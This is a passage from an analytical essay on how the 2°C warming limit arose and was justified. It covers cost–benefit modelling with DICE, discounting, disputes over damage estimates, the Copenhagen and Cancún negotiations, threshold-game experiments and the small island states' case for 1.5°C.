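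Tol's complaint about methods also applies to *Millions at Risk*, a study the German council used in 2003 to strengthen its case for 2°C. Martin Parry and colleagues estimated how many people climate change would expose to hunger, water shortage and other dangers, and found that the number short of water rose steeply at a certain level of warming. Jaeger and Jaeger report Tol's objection that this result does not account for people's ability to respond, for example by using water differently. They add that the study was an odd choice of evidence for 2°C because, taken at face value, it seems to support a limit of 1.5°C.

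Jaeger and Jaeger correct Tol's history of the limit. He had traced it to the German council in 1995 and dismissed Nordhaus's part in it by citing a 1991 paper that doesn't mention 2°C, but the passage from the 1970s shows that Nordhaus did play a part. They concede that neither the fear of a catastrophic threshold nor a comparison of costs and benefits explains why 2°C is better than other possible limits. They defend it as a number on which states could coordinate, a different kind of justification from those given by Nordhaus and the German council.

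Otto and Held answer Tol more directly, by arguing that he applied the wrong test. Emissions raise concentrations, concentrations raise temperatures, and higher temperatures ruin crops and cost money. To weigh costs against benefits, an economist has to estimate every link in that chain, and the later links are the least certain. A precautionary approach sets the limit at the point in the chain where knowledge runs out. In the mid-1990s scientists knew a fair amount about temperature but little about the eventual damage in money, so a limit based on past temperatures was a reasonable choice. This is a good defence of setting a temperature limit before there were reliable damage estimates, but it doesn't justify the half-degree margin or the figure of 550 ppm.

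### Whether the number has a clear origin

Cointe and colleagues conclude that the 2°C figure has "no clear origin" and that neither compelling scientific evidence nor an informed choice by negotiators led to its adoption. In their account, different groups used it for different purposes until it appeared in so many places that it was hard to avoid.

This overstates the history. The number can be traced in documents from Nordhaus through the 1990 report and the German statement to the 1996 decision. Schellnhuber told Carlo Jaeger that the council's reasoning in 1995 was his own. Jaeger and Jaeger say that the council, and Schellnhuber in particular, convinced Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister. She chaired the Berlin conference and was one of the ministers behind the EU decision a year later. The link from the council to the EU decision is the weakest. The evidence for it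 comes largely from Schellnhuber's recollections and a colleague at his own institute, and the sentence the ministers adopted mentions the speed of warming but not the temperatures of the Eem.

Cointe and colleagues are more convincing about the justification. Each derivation of 2°C depends on a choice that could have been made differently. Nordhaus wrote "2° or 3°", Rijsberman and Swart offered 1°C as well, and the German council added half a degree to be generous. The agreement among the three derivations adds little support for the number, because they measured from different starting points and the later ones were probably not independent of the earlier ones. None of them shows that 2°C is a better limit than 1.5°C or 2.5°C.

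## The economic optimum as a rival to a fixed limit

William Nordhaus, who first suggested 2°C, later developed a method that usually gave a higher number. He looked for the warming level that would leave the world best off after paying for both emission cuts and the damage from remaining emissions, whereas a guardrail starts from intolerable harms. At this level, which economists call the cost–benefit optimum, one more unit of emission cuts would cost as much as the damage it avoids. When Nordhaus won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, his published optimum was about 3.5°C in 2100.

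### Calculating an optimum

Nordhaus's model is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which dates from around 1990. It represents the world as one economy with a single good, which people can consume, invest or spend on cutting emissions. The remaining emissions warm the planet, and the warming destroys part of future output. A computer searches for the path of investment and emissions cuts that gives the greatest total well-being over several centuries.

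Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the 2023 version of the model. An earlier working paper with the same title, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), lists the numbers behind its equations. The cost of cutting emissions is:

C = b × μ^2.6

Here C is the share of world output spent on cuts in a year, μ is the fraction of emissions removed, and b is the share of output it would take to remove all of them. In 2020 b was about 11 per cent, so halving emissions would have cost about 1.8 per cent of output. People make the cheapest cuts first, so removing the last tenth of emissions costs about 95 times as much as removing the first. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that b falls to 2.7 per cent by 2100.

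The damage function converts warming into lost output:

D = a × T²

D is the share of output lost in a year, T is the warming in °C since pre-industrial times, and a is a constant, 0.003467 in the working paper. Damage is 1.4 per cent of output at 2°C and 3.1 per cent at 3°C. Because the formula squares the warming, the third degree of warming does five times as much damage as the first.

As emission cuts deepen, each further cut costs more and avoids less damage. The economic optimum is the point where cutting one more tonne would cost as much as the damage it avoids. If a tonne would do $60 of damage, cutting it is worthwhile at $40 but not at $80. Economists call the damage from one extra tonne, in today's money, the social cost of carbon.

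### Discounting the future

Most of that damage comes decades or centuries after the emissions, while the bill for cutting them comes now. To compare the two, economists shrink future losses by a yearly discount rate:

r = ρ + ηg

- r is the discount rate.
- ρ is pure time preference, the rate at which well-being counts for less merely because it comes later.
- η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income.
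- g is the growth rate of consumption per person.

A loss t years away is worth e^(−rt) times its full amount today. The table compares Nordhaus's earlier values with the pair that Nicholas Stern used in his 2006 review for the British government, applying 2 per cent growth to both:

| | Nordhaus | Stern's ρ and η |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| η | 1.45 | 1 |
| g | 2% | 2% |
| r | 4.4% | 2.1% |
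| Value today of a $1 trillion loss in 100 years | about $12 billion | about $122 billion |

The results in the two columns differ tenfold, although neither column contains any climate science. The choice of ρ accounts for a factor of about four, and the choice of η accounts for the rest.

*Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues, 2020) points out that with ρ at 1.5 per cent, the well-being of someone living a century from now counts 77 per cent less than that of someone alive today. Many people think all generations should count equally. Some would set ρ at 0.1 per cent to allow for the small chance that humanity dies out first. Nordhaus chose his values to match interest rates and returns on capital, which show how people trade the present against the future. But those rates reflect choices such as saving for one's own retirement, which are not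 decisions about how much the lives of one's great-grandchildren matter.

The growth term is easier to defend. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, people in a century will be about seven times richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. But if consumption shrank by 1 per cent a year, Nordhaus's parameter values would give a discount rate of almost zero, and the future loss would count nearly in full.

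The philosopher Kelleher (2019), in *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize*, calls Nordhaus's high discount rates a key reason why he has always labelled the 2°C limit "sub-optimal". The 2023 working paper supports this. Its main result is an optimum of 2.7°C in 2100, with a discount rate that starts at 4.5 per cent and declines. Fixed rates give these results:

| Discount rate | Optimal warming in 2100 |
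|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0°C |
| 4% | 2.9°C |
| 3% | 2.6°C |
| 2% | 2.2°C |
| 1% | 1.9°C |

Different models agree fairly well when they use the same discount rate. At 2 per cent, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* puts the damage from one tonne at $185, and Barrage and Nordhaus get $176. The United States government was using $51 when the first of these estimates was made.

### How the optimum came down

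Hänsel and colleagues updated DICE but kept its structure. They replaced its model of how the air, land and oceans exchange carbon, which had overstated how much each tonne adds to the atmosphere on low-emission paths, and adjusted its temperature response to match larger climate models. These two changes alone lowered the optimum from 3.5°C to just under 3°C. Raising the estimated damage at 3°C of warming from 2.1 to 6.7 per cent of output lowered it further, to 2.2°C.

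The discounting values came from a survey of 173 experts. When the model was run with each expert's values, the median result was 2.0°C. Using the median ρ and the median η instead gave 1.7°C. With deeper assumed cuts in gases other than carbon dioxide, such as methane, the optimum reached 2.0°C even with Nordhaus's discounting. After all the updates, the 2°C limit was optimal under about three-quarters of the experts' views, and the 1.5°C limit under about a third.

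Nordhaus's own optimum also fell, to 2.6°C in the published 2024 version of his paper with Lint Barrage. The working paper had given 2.7°C. Nordhaus and Barrage almost doubled the damage estimate, slightly lowered the discount rate, adopted a carbon model similar to Hänsel and colleagues', and allowed policy to reduce other greenhouse gases. They did not work out how much each change contributed. The remaining gap between 2.6°C and 2.0°C comes largely from damages and discounting. The working paper's optimum is 1.9°C when damages are about three times as high.

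Other economists have reached the Paris range by changing different parts of DICE. Rebonato, Kainth and colleagues, in *Optimal climate policy with negative emissions*, give a large role to machines and other methods that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and find that 1.5°C to 2°C is optimal. So the method does not inherently favour a high optimum. But the optimum can fall by a degree and a half in a few years, mostly because economists change contested inputs, and this makes it a poor basis for a treaty.

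### The trouble with the damage estimates

The damage function is probably the weakest part of the calculation. Of the 3.1 per cent loss that Barrage and Nordhaus assume at 3°C, 1.6 percentage points come from published studies, which mostly leave out extreme weather, the loss of species and social unrest. Another percentage point comes from a study of tipping points, such as the melting of ice sheets. Barrage and Nordhaus added the last half-point themselves to allow for whatever is missing, and they warn that the function is unsuitable above 4°C.

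Even the higher estimates depend partly on researchers' choices. Hänsel and colleagues, who include Thomas Sterner, took their 6.7 per cent from a survey of the research that Sterner wrote with Peter Howard. Barrage and Nordhaus used Howard and Sterner's work for their pessimistic case and chose 9 per cent.

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz and two colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published a much larger estimate in *Nature*, based on 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions. PIK's *38 trillion dollars in damages each year* announced that past emissions had already committed the world to losing 19 per cent of income by 2049, compared with an economy without further climate change. DICE-2023 puts the loss at about 1.5 per cent for the warming it projects in 2050. For 2100 the Potsdam estimate was 62 per cent, about three times earlier estimates, according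 to Fergana News. Researchers at Stanford then found that errors in the data for Uzbekistan had significantly inflated the worldwide result.

The Potsdam team corrected the data and changed its method, which lowered the estimated mid-century loss to 17 per cent, as PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) reports. *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper in December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) maintains that the damage until mid-century still outweighs the cost of cutting emissions, though the revised analysis had not yet passed peer review. A network of central bankers and financial supervisors had only just used the retracted study to update their climate scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

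None of the optima above depends on the retracted paper, because each came before it or used other damage estimates. The retraction shows how fragile damage estimates can be, since one country's faulty records can noticeably change a forecast for the whole world, but it doesn't show that the low estimates are right.

### Catastrophes that have no price

Defenders of a fixed limit argue that the worst outcomes do not belong in a cost–benefit analysis at all, a more basic objection than bad data. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman gave this argument its mathematical form in 2009.

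He started from the fact that nobody has observed a modern society at 6°C or 10°C of warming. Scientists have to infer the chance of such extremes from limited evidence, so the probability they assign should fall only slowly as the extremes get worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. The value of an extra dollar also rises steeply as people approach destitution. In DICE's formula for well-being, with η at 1.45, a dollar is worth about 800 times as much to someone living on a hundredth of today's income.

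Suppose disasters are ranked by severity, and each is half as likely as the one before but four times as bad. Each then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total has no upper limit and the estimate depends on where the economist stops counting. If each were instead a tenth as likely as the one before, the additions would shrink and the total would approach a finite limit. Weitzman argued that nobody knows that the probability of climate disasters falls fast enough for this. The standard damage function hides the problem because it puts the loss at 10°C of warming at only about 35 per cent of output.

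Nordhaus replied in *Climate change*, his 2018 prize lecture (published in The Nobel Prizes, 2022), that DICE already includes a premium for unlikely disasters and that there is "no serious evidence" of a fat tail in damages. The second claim is not very reassuring, because the evidence would have to come from temperatures that no economy has experienced. A better reply to Weitzman is that an unlimited expected loss would justify spending everything on the climate, but also on asteroids or pandemics. His argument also doesn't single out 2°C, since some chance of catastrophe remains at 1.5°C. Weitzman gives a good reason to distrust the optimum and aim below it, but he does not say how far below.

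### Losses that money cannot replace

The DICE model has only one good, so enough extra income can make up for any loss. Defenders of guardrails deny that income can make up for the loss of a species, a human life or a country. Nordhaus concedes that moral objections have firmer grounds when economists put a price on damaged health or on the submergence of "entire island cultures". But he argues that leaving such losses out of the calculation is worse, because that treats them as worth nothing.

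Economists can include deaths when they calculate an optimum. *The mortality cost of carbon* adds deaths from changing temperatures to the DICE model. Economists can count the extra deaths from a tonne of carbon dioxide without putting a price on them, but to find an optimum they must convert those deaths into money and discount them. Road authorities also value deaths in money when they decide whether a safer junction is worth building, and few people object.

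Cost-benefit models can also allow for scarcity, though standard DICE does not. If nothing can replace coral reefs, then as people get richer they will value the surviving ones more. If that value grows by 2 per cent a year, the loss of a reef in 100 years counts more than seven times as much today as it would if the value stayed constant, at the same discount rate.

The reply is weaker when the loss is a whole country. A price can measure how much other people would pay to save an atoll state, but the same sum wouldn't necessarily compensate the islanders for losing it.

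### Gains and losses in different places

A global sum also does not show who gains and who loses. DICE averages consumption across everyone alive, so a dollar gained by a Texan oil worker offsets a dollar lost by a Bangladeshi farmer. The model uses η to give an extra dollar less weight when future people are richer, but it does not adjust for differences between rich and poor people in the same year. Nordhaus expects the heaviest damage in low-income and tropical regions.

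The usual answer in economics is that if the total is larger, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. On this view, governments should maximise the total and deal with fairness through payments. But no one can force the winners to pay, and even full payment would not settle whether the losers had consented to the risk.

Barrage and Nordhaus do not claim that the income distribution in their model is fair. They compare themselves to a marine biologist, who makes no moral judgement about what whales eat. The comparison is reasonable for a forecast, but less so when someone offers the optimum as advice.

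Economists have a stronger point about the costs of a temperature limit. The limit protects people from climate damage but doesn't determine who pays for that protection, so the costs can fall on the wrong people. Nordhaus says it would be like "burning down the village to save it" if reaching 1.5°C meant deep cuts in living standards in poor countries.

### The price in every limit

Economists argue that any fixed limit on warming implies a price, even if some of the losses it is meant to prevent are beyond price. Staying below the limit requires a last and most expensive cut in emissions, and governments that insist on that cut show that they consider it worth the money.

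DICE can be used to calculate this price. In the 2024 paper, the social cost of carbon for 2020 is $50 a tonne at the optimum, $75 with a 2°C limit and $3,557 with a 1.5°C limit. Barrage and Nordhaus explain that a strict limit has the same effect as a damage function that rises sharply at the limit. They regard the 1.5°C limit as infeasible in their model because meeting it would require either an implausibly fast fall in emissions or an economic collapse of around 75 per cent. No government would accept such a collapse, so a promise to stay below a limit "whatever the cost" always has an unstated exception. The tolerable windows method allowed for this by letting governments limit the speed of emission cuts.

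I would put the implication the other way round from most economists' critics: knowing the price makes the case for 2°C stronger.

 

Compared with current policies, the optimal path in the 2024 paper makes the world about $120 trillion better off in today's money, and the stricter 2°C path about $107 trillion, or 90 per cent of that gain. The difference of about $12 trillion is 0.2 per cent of the value of all future consumption in the model.

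That difference works like an insurance premium, worth paying if holding warming to 2°C instead of 2.6°C removed a one in a hundred chance of losing about a fifth of all future consumption. Nobody knows whether the chance is that high, but the premium looks modest given how little anyone knows about extreme outcomes. The true premium would be higher, since Barrage and Nordhaus assume that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price. In his lecture, Nordhaus estimated that realistic policies might double the cost of cutting emissions.

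### Taking the limit as given

Many economists have settled on a compromise called cost-effectiveness analysis, in which governments choose the limit on whatever grounds they like and economists look for the cheapest way to meet it. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* describes two ways of running the DICE model. In the standard form, the cost of cutting the last tonne of emissions must equal the damage avoided by cutting it. In the other, the researcher enters a temperature target and the model looks for the cheapest path that meets it.

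The central rule is that the last tonne cut should cost the same everywhere. If a steelworks pays $200 to cut a tonne while a power station could do so for $20, moving the cut to the power station saves $180 with the same effect on the climate. A single carbon price achieves this because every firm makes the cuts that cost less than the price. For the 2°C path, Barrage and Nordhaus calculate a world price of $200 a tonne by 2050, compared with $115 for their economic optimum.

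A pure cost-effectiveness study needs no damage function, so it avoids the disputes over Uzbekistan's data and the value of an atoll, but it also can't show whether the limit is sensible. *History of the 2°C climate target* (Randalls, 2010) records economists' complaints that 2°C was infeasible, expensive and the wrong way to frame climate policy. Finding the cheapest route to the limit doesn't resolve any of these complaints. It does estimate the cost of meeting the limit, which governments can compare with the harm they hope to avoid.

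The discount rate still affects when the cuts happen. At a high rate, a dollar spent in 2080 counts for very little today, so the cheapest path tends to postpone expensive cuts and rely on later generations to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Two governments with the same limit can therefore disagree about how much of the work to leave to people not yet born.

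## Why states could agree on a temperature, 2005 to 2010

Between 2005 and 2010, 2°C went from a European position to one that nearly every government had accepted, although the case for it had not improved. By 2007, research was placing some serious harms well below 2°C, while rising emissions were making the limit harder to meet. Cointe and colleagues therefore describe it as both too lax and too ambitious. Governments still accepted it, largely because a temperature was much easier to agree on than an amount of emissions.

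### The package around the number

The Kyoto Protocol's first targets ran only to 2012, and governments needed something to follow them. In 2005 the leaders of the G8, a group of eight large industrial powers, promised at Gleneagles in Scotland to press for talks on long-term action. Two years later, in Bali, the COP gave a working group until the end of 2009 to reach a deal. The deal was supposed to include a long-term global goal for cutting emissions, which is different from a temperature limit.

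The EU always proposed 2°C together with a greenhouse gas concentration, and later added a year by which world emissions should peak and a cut to reach by 2050. By 2008 it also wanted industrial countries to cut emissions by 2020 to between 25 and 40 per cent below 1990 levels, and developing countries to hold theirs 15 to 30 per cent below the projected level. These numbers depend on one another. In the tables of the IPCC's 2007 assessment, a lower temperature goes with a lower concentration, an earlier peak and deeper cuts. Negotiators came to expect that choosing one number would largely determine the others.

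### L'Aquila, July 2009

The G8 leaders issued their declaration, *Responsible Leadership for a Sustainable Future* (2009), in L'Aquila, Italy, on 8 July. Its climate section recognised "the broad scientific view" that warming "ought not to exceed 2°C". This was new for the United States, which had been reluctant to accept the limit, as SAnews' *G8 leaders lower target of emission reduction* (2009) points out. The leaders also specified emission cuts for 2050 of at least 50 per cent worldwide and 80 per cent or more for developed countries.

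The next day the same leaders met those of China, India, Brazil and other large economies in the 17-member Major Economies Forum. Its statement, the *Declaration of the Leaders the Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate* (White House, 2009), has almost the same sentence about 2°C but neither percentage. The leaders promised only to work towards "a global goal for substantially reducing global emissions by 2050". According to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, the emerging economies endorsed the temperature limit but would not yet agree to halve world emissions. The EU called the result a "beneficial but insufficient breakthrough", according to an Agence Europe headline (2009).

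Arithmetic shows why a government might accept the temperature and refuse the percentages. If industrial countries produced 60 of every 100 tonnes emitted in 1990 and developing countries produced 40, halving the total would leave 50 tonnes. An 80 per cent cut by industrial countries would leave them 12 tonnes and developing countries the other 38. That is slightly less than developing countries emitted in 1990, when they had far fewer people and much smaller economies. The G8's two figures therefore implied a cap on developing countries that the G8 had not mentioned. In the forum's declaration, the leaders described development and the eradication of poverty as the "first and overriding priorities" of those countries.

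Nobody could use the same subtraction to get from 2°C to a country's share of emissions. Governments would first have to settle how sensitive the climate is, what chance of exceeding 2°C they would accept, and how to divide the effort among countries.

### What the Copenhagen draft still contained

Most of the package remained in the negotiating text until the last days of the Copenhagen conference in December 2009. UNFCCC's *Work undertaken by the Conference of the Parties at its fifteenth session* (2010) reproduces the working group's draft as it stood on 17 and 18 December, with disputed wording in square brackets. The options for the temperature limit were 2°C, 1.5°C and 1°C. The options for world emissions were a cut of 50, 85 or 95 per cent from 1990 levels by 2050, and a peak in 2015 or "as soon as possible". Michael Zammit Cutajar, the working group's chair, had already left concentration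 levels out of an earlier draft.

The bracketed passages don't identify who proposed them, but several explain the resistance to the emission figures. One would have made the temperature limit conditional on "a paradigm for equal access to global atmospheric resources". Another treated the past emissions of rich countries as an "emission debt". A third would have required developed countries to cut their emissions by more than 100 per cent by 2040, which means taking more greenhouse gas out of the air than they put in. In the example above, if the industrial countries emitted nothing, the developing countries would have 50 tonnes instead of 38. So a developing country could object to a global cut because the cut for rich countries was too small, without opposing climate policy.

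Cointe and colleagues report that China and India refused any commitment unless industrial countries did much more. According to Baptiste Legay, whom they interviewed in 2010, China tried to make energy efficiency the yardstick instead. The proposal got little support, partly because the poorest countries in China's own bloc were asking for a 1.5°C limit. The United States also had reason to avoid a detailed package because its domestic politics left little room for quick cuts, so a temperature limit with no commitments attached suited both sides.

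### "Recognizing the scientific view"

Late on 18 December, leaders settled on the *Copenhagen Accord*. They promised to cooperate more, "recognizing the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. They set no figure for emissions in 2050 and agreed that emissions should peak "as soon as possible", according to extracts in the blog post *Emissions targets* (2009).

The phrase about science is misleading, since the IPCC had never recommended the limit. Attributing the number to science was convenient because governments didn't have to defend it as their own choice or admit that they had accepted a European proposal. Journalists went further in attributing the limit to science. After L'Aquila, DW's *Big climate deal* (2009) reported that leaders had accepted a "scientific contention" that warming above 2°C would be catastrophic, although their declaration contains no such claim.

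The Accord also omits the words "above pre-industrial levels", which both L'Aquila texts include. Without them, a government could count from the 1990s and allow about 0.6°C more warming, because the world had warmed by that much between the start of the nineteenth century and the end of the twentieth. The Accord also does not specify whether the limit applies in 2100 or after the climate has fully adjusted, which takes longer and ends at a higher temperature.

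A few governments objected bitterly, and the conference did not adopt the Accord. C2ES's *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties* describes a procedural compromise that gave the Accord some formal status, and calls its 2°C goal "aspirational". UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Climate Change Conference* says of this goal that there was "no agreement on how to do this in practical terms". Countries were to submit emission pledges of their own choosing by the end of January 2010.

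The parties formally adopted the limit a year later in Cancún, at around 3.30 a.m. on 11 December 2010, according to *Global Climate*. They restored the pre-industrial baseline and recognised that they "should take urgent action to meet this long-term goal", in the passage reproduced by Gender Climate Tracker. They also agreed to review whether to strengthen the limit, possibly to 1.5°C, according to the UNFCCC's *The Cancun Agreements at a glance*.

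| Text | Wording on 2°C | Baseline | World emissions in 2050 | What governments took on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G8, July 2009 | "ought not to exceed" | Pre-industrial | At least 50% lower | A "willingness to share" the goal of halving emissions |
| Major Economies Forum, July 2009 | "ought not to exceed" | Pre-industrial | No figure | To look for a global goal before Copenhagen |
| Copenhagen Accord, December 2009 | "should be below" | None | No figure | To submit pledges of their own choosing |
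| Cancún Agreements, December 2010 | "hold the increase" below | Pre-industrial | No figure | To take "urgent action", with a "should" |

The limit rose in status from a leaders' statement to a COP decision, but none of the four texts required any country to cut its emissions by a specific number of tonnes.

### A number that different people could use

Cointe and colleagues argue that 2°C succeeded because it was the easiest option to understand, the vaguest and the least directly binding. A concentration is measurable to within a few parts per million, so everyone would know when the world had passed 450 ppm. It is much harder to tell when average warming has passed 2°C, and harder still to say which emissions would take it there. In the IPCC's 2007 tables, 2°C was compatible with at least two different concentration levels, depending on the risk of failure that governments would accept.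 A government could therefore support the limit in good faith and choose the interpretation that cost it least.

They call 2°C a "boundary object", a term that the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced in 1989. Groups with different purposes can all use a boundary object, because it is loose enough for each to interpret in its own way and stable enough for all to recognise as the same thing. In the climate talks, the EU treated 2°C as the first number in a package of emissions cuts. Island governments saw it as an amount of damage that they considered too great. Economists and climate modellers used it as an input to their calculations.

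Cointe and colleagues support this account partly by counting how often each proposed target appeared in scientific papers, expert reports and negotiating documents. Mentions of 2°C and of concentration levels followed similar trends until the talks began in earnest after Bali. Then mentions of 2°C rose sharply, while mentions of concentrations declined. The researchers warn that their software was at an early stage and may have missed synonyms. The count also can't show motives, but the target that constrained governments least outlasted the others, which fits their explanation well.

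Vagueness explains why governments chose a temperature, but not why they chose 2°C, because 1°C and 1.5°C are just as vague. One explanation is what is now called a focal point, which the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had no way of arranging it. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon because each person expected the other to think of it, though it was no better than other places. By 2009 the EU had been promoting 2°C in the talks for several years, the IPCC had discussed it, and it lay between what the island states wanted and what the big emitters would have preferred. A government looking for a number that others might accept would have thought of it first.

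A focal point is useful because everyone understands it in the same way, while a boundary object is useful because people can work with it even if they understand it differently. The 2°C limit was a focal point for choosing which number to write down, but it didn't help decide what each country should then do, such as how many coal plants to close.

Even so, the number had some force once governments had agreed to it, because anyone could compare their pledges with it, which they could not do with the word "dangerous". Within a year the UN Environment Programme had added up the pledges and found that emissions in 2020 would be at least 5 billion tonnes above the level consistent with 2°C.

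### When a threshold helps people cooperate

A more hopeful theory of limits is that if everyone knows disaster lies just past a certain point, self-interest may be enough to keep them on the safe side of it. Economists test this with a threshold public-goods game. A public good benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. In the threshold version, players suffer a large loss unless their combined contributions reach a certain total, much as a flood wall is useless if it is a foot too low.

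Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ran such a game with 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. Players first announced a nonbinding target for the group and a nonbinding pledge of their own, then all bought their chips at the same time.

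Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 135. The last player's 15 chips cost €6 and save her €15, so she buys them. If the others have bought nothing, she can't reach 150 alone, so she keeps her money. Whether it pays to contribute depends on what she expects the others to do. This is a coordination problem, which people are usually good at solving when they can talk to each other. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement".

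Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. The player who buys it gains 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and the usual 5, but pays €1. The ten players together gain €2, so as a group they should buy the chip, but no single player has a reason to, and they are back to a free-rider problem.

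The switch between the two problems comes at a definite point. If the range is w chips wide, a €1 chip pays for itself when:

15/w + 0.05 ≥ 1

That is true only if w is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges on both sides of this value, and used a computerised spinning wheel to pick the actual threshold after the players had chosen.

| Threshold (chips) | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
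|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 game, the other six groups still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. With only ten groups for each range, the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the drop from the second row to the third is too large for that. Trust fell sharply along with contributions (last column).

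The same researchers' 2012 experiment had found that uncertainty about the location of the threshold destroyed cooperation, while uncertainty about the size of the loss had no effect. Still, an uncertain threshold seems to be better than none. In Barrett and Dannenberg's *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014), groups that faced no threshold bought 49 chips on average, groups whose threshold lay between 100 and 200 bought 77, and groups with a known threshold of 150 bought 151. The results for the two threshold games match those in the other paper so closely that they probably come from the same sessions, so they are not a separate confirmation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* concludes that it was useful to describe the aim of the climate talks as avoiding danger, since countries may do more than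 they would against gradual warming, though perhaps not enough.

### Students, states and cliffs

Students playing for a few euros may not behave as governments do. The players were identical, whereas states differ greatly in wealth, past emissions and what they stand to lose. Each student also had €20 that could not be spent on chips, so nobody could finish the game having lost their own money. Governments answer to voters and industries, and they meet every year, so they can punish or reward one another in ways the students could not. Barrett and Dannenberg call the chips a metaphor and say that applying the model to the real climate would take further research.

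The figure of 15.8 chips is specific to the laboratory, but the reasoning behind it applies more readily to governments because it depends on what each participant gains from one more unit of effort. A government that can't tell whether its own cuts will decide the outcome is tempted to hold back, like the student with the €1 chip, and probably more strongly, because its voters pay for the cuts.

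The other, more damaging objection to the hopeful theory is that nobody knows whether 2°C is a threshold for disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg mention an estimate that the polar ice sheets could tip at a carbon dioxide concentration anywhere from 350 to 550 ppm, when the air already held about 400 ppm. Barrett told Climate Central that this kind of uncertainty can never fall to near zero. The students cooperated because they knew where disaster would strike, whereas governments can agree on a 2°C limit but can't agree that disaster will strike at 2.1°C.

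The Cancún agreement gave governments a common limit of 2°C, but it attached no penalty to missing it and didn't change what each government gained by leaving others to cut emissions. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when there is no clear natural penalty, the parties have to create one. They cite the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which used trade restrictions as its penalty.

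## The islands' case for 1.5°C and the consent of those at risk

The small island states never agreed that 2°C was tolerable. They started asking for a lower limit a year before the Copenhagen summit, and more than 100 governments supported them by the time leaders wrote 2°C into the Accord. They also objected to other countries deciding how much warming the islands should bear.

### From Poznan to Cancún

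In 2008 the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) commissioned research from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which found that 2°C of warming would be devastating for small islands. That December, at the COP in Poznan, Poland, the alliance called for a limit of 1.5°C. *Leading from the Frontline* (Morgan, Carter and Manoa 2024), a history of Pacific climate diplomacy, reports that "1.5 to stay alive" quickly became a rallying cry.

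Little research supported the exact figure of 1.5°C. As the Washington Post reported in 2015, many climate studies had compared 2°C with much higher levels of warming, so scientists knew little about the benefits of keeping warming half a degree lower. *1.5 Degrees Was Never the End of the World* describes 1.5°C as a "reasonable half-step down" from 2°C. The alliance rejects this view, calling the limit "not an arbitrary goal" in its 2026 press release *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C*. The islands had good reasons to want a stricter limit, but the evidence available in 2008 did not favour 1.5°C over 1.4°C or 1.2°C.

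Larger neighbours pressed the island states to give up the 1.5°C limit. In August 2009 the Australian prime minister, Kevin Rudd, persuaded Pacific leaders to sign a statement accepting a 2°C limit and a halving of world emissions by 2050. His government had announced a $150 million climate programme for the Pacific. In Copenhagen the leaders returned to the AOSIS position, and Tuvalu's prime minister complained that Rudd was lobbying Pacific governments to weaken it.

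On 16 December 2009 Tillman Thomas, the prime minister of Grenada, spoke for AOSIS at the conference. He asked governments to keep warming "well below 1.5 degrees Celsius", according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. African countries had joined the campaign by then. Bruno Sekoli of Lesotho, who chaired the least developed countries, said that 2°C of warming would leave millions of people suffering from hunger, disease, floods and water shortages.

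Two days later the Accord made 2°C the goal and left 1.5°C to a future assessment. Eventually 141 countries signed up to the Accord. The Convention has fewer than 200 parties, so more than 40 countries must have backed both 1.5°C and the Accord. The Accord also promised developing countries $100 billion a year by 2020, which was probably hard to turn down. In Cancún the islands got governments to promise a review of the case for 1.5°C, but according to Common Dreams, governments kept putting it off.

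### The argument

No delegate set it out quite so formally, but the islands' case comes to this:

1. Warming of 2°C threatens the existence of some states.
2. Those states did almost nothing to cause it.
3. Nobody may impose such a loss on others without their consent.
4. The limit must therefore be one that those states can survive.

Unlike a cost–benefit calculation, this argument applies regardless of the threatened states' size, because if those states must consent to their loss, how much everyone else gains is irrelevant.

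Warming of 2°C is a real threat to low-lying island nations. In 1990 the IPCC listed nations that lie almost entirely within three metres of sea level, among them Kiribati, Tuvalu, the Maldives and the Marshall Islands. Research cited by the Washington Post suggests that each degree of warming eventually raises the sea by about 2.3 metres, so 2°C would raise it by about 4.6 metres. That would take many centuries, and island leaders have sometimes expected their countries to disappear much sooner. In 1988 President Ieremia Tabai of Kiribati warned that, if the scientists were right, countries like his would be gone within 50 to 60 years. But floods and salty wells can drive people out long before the land is under water.

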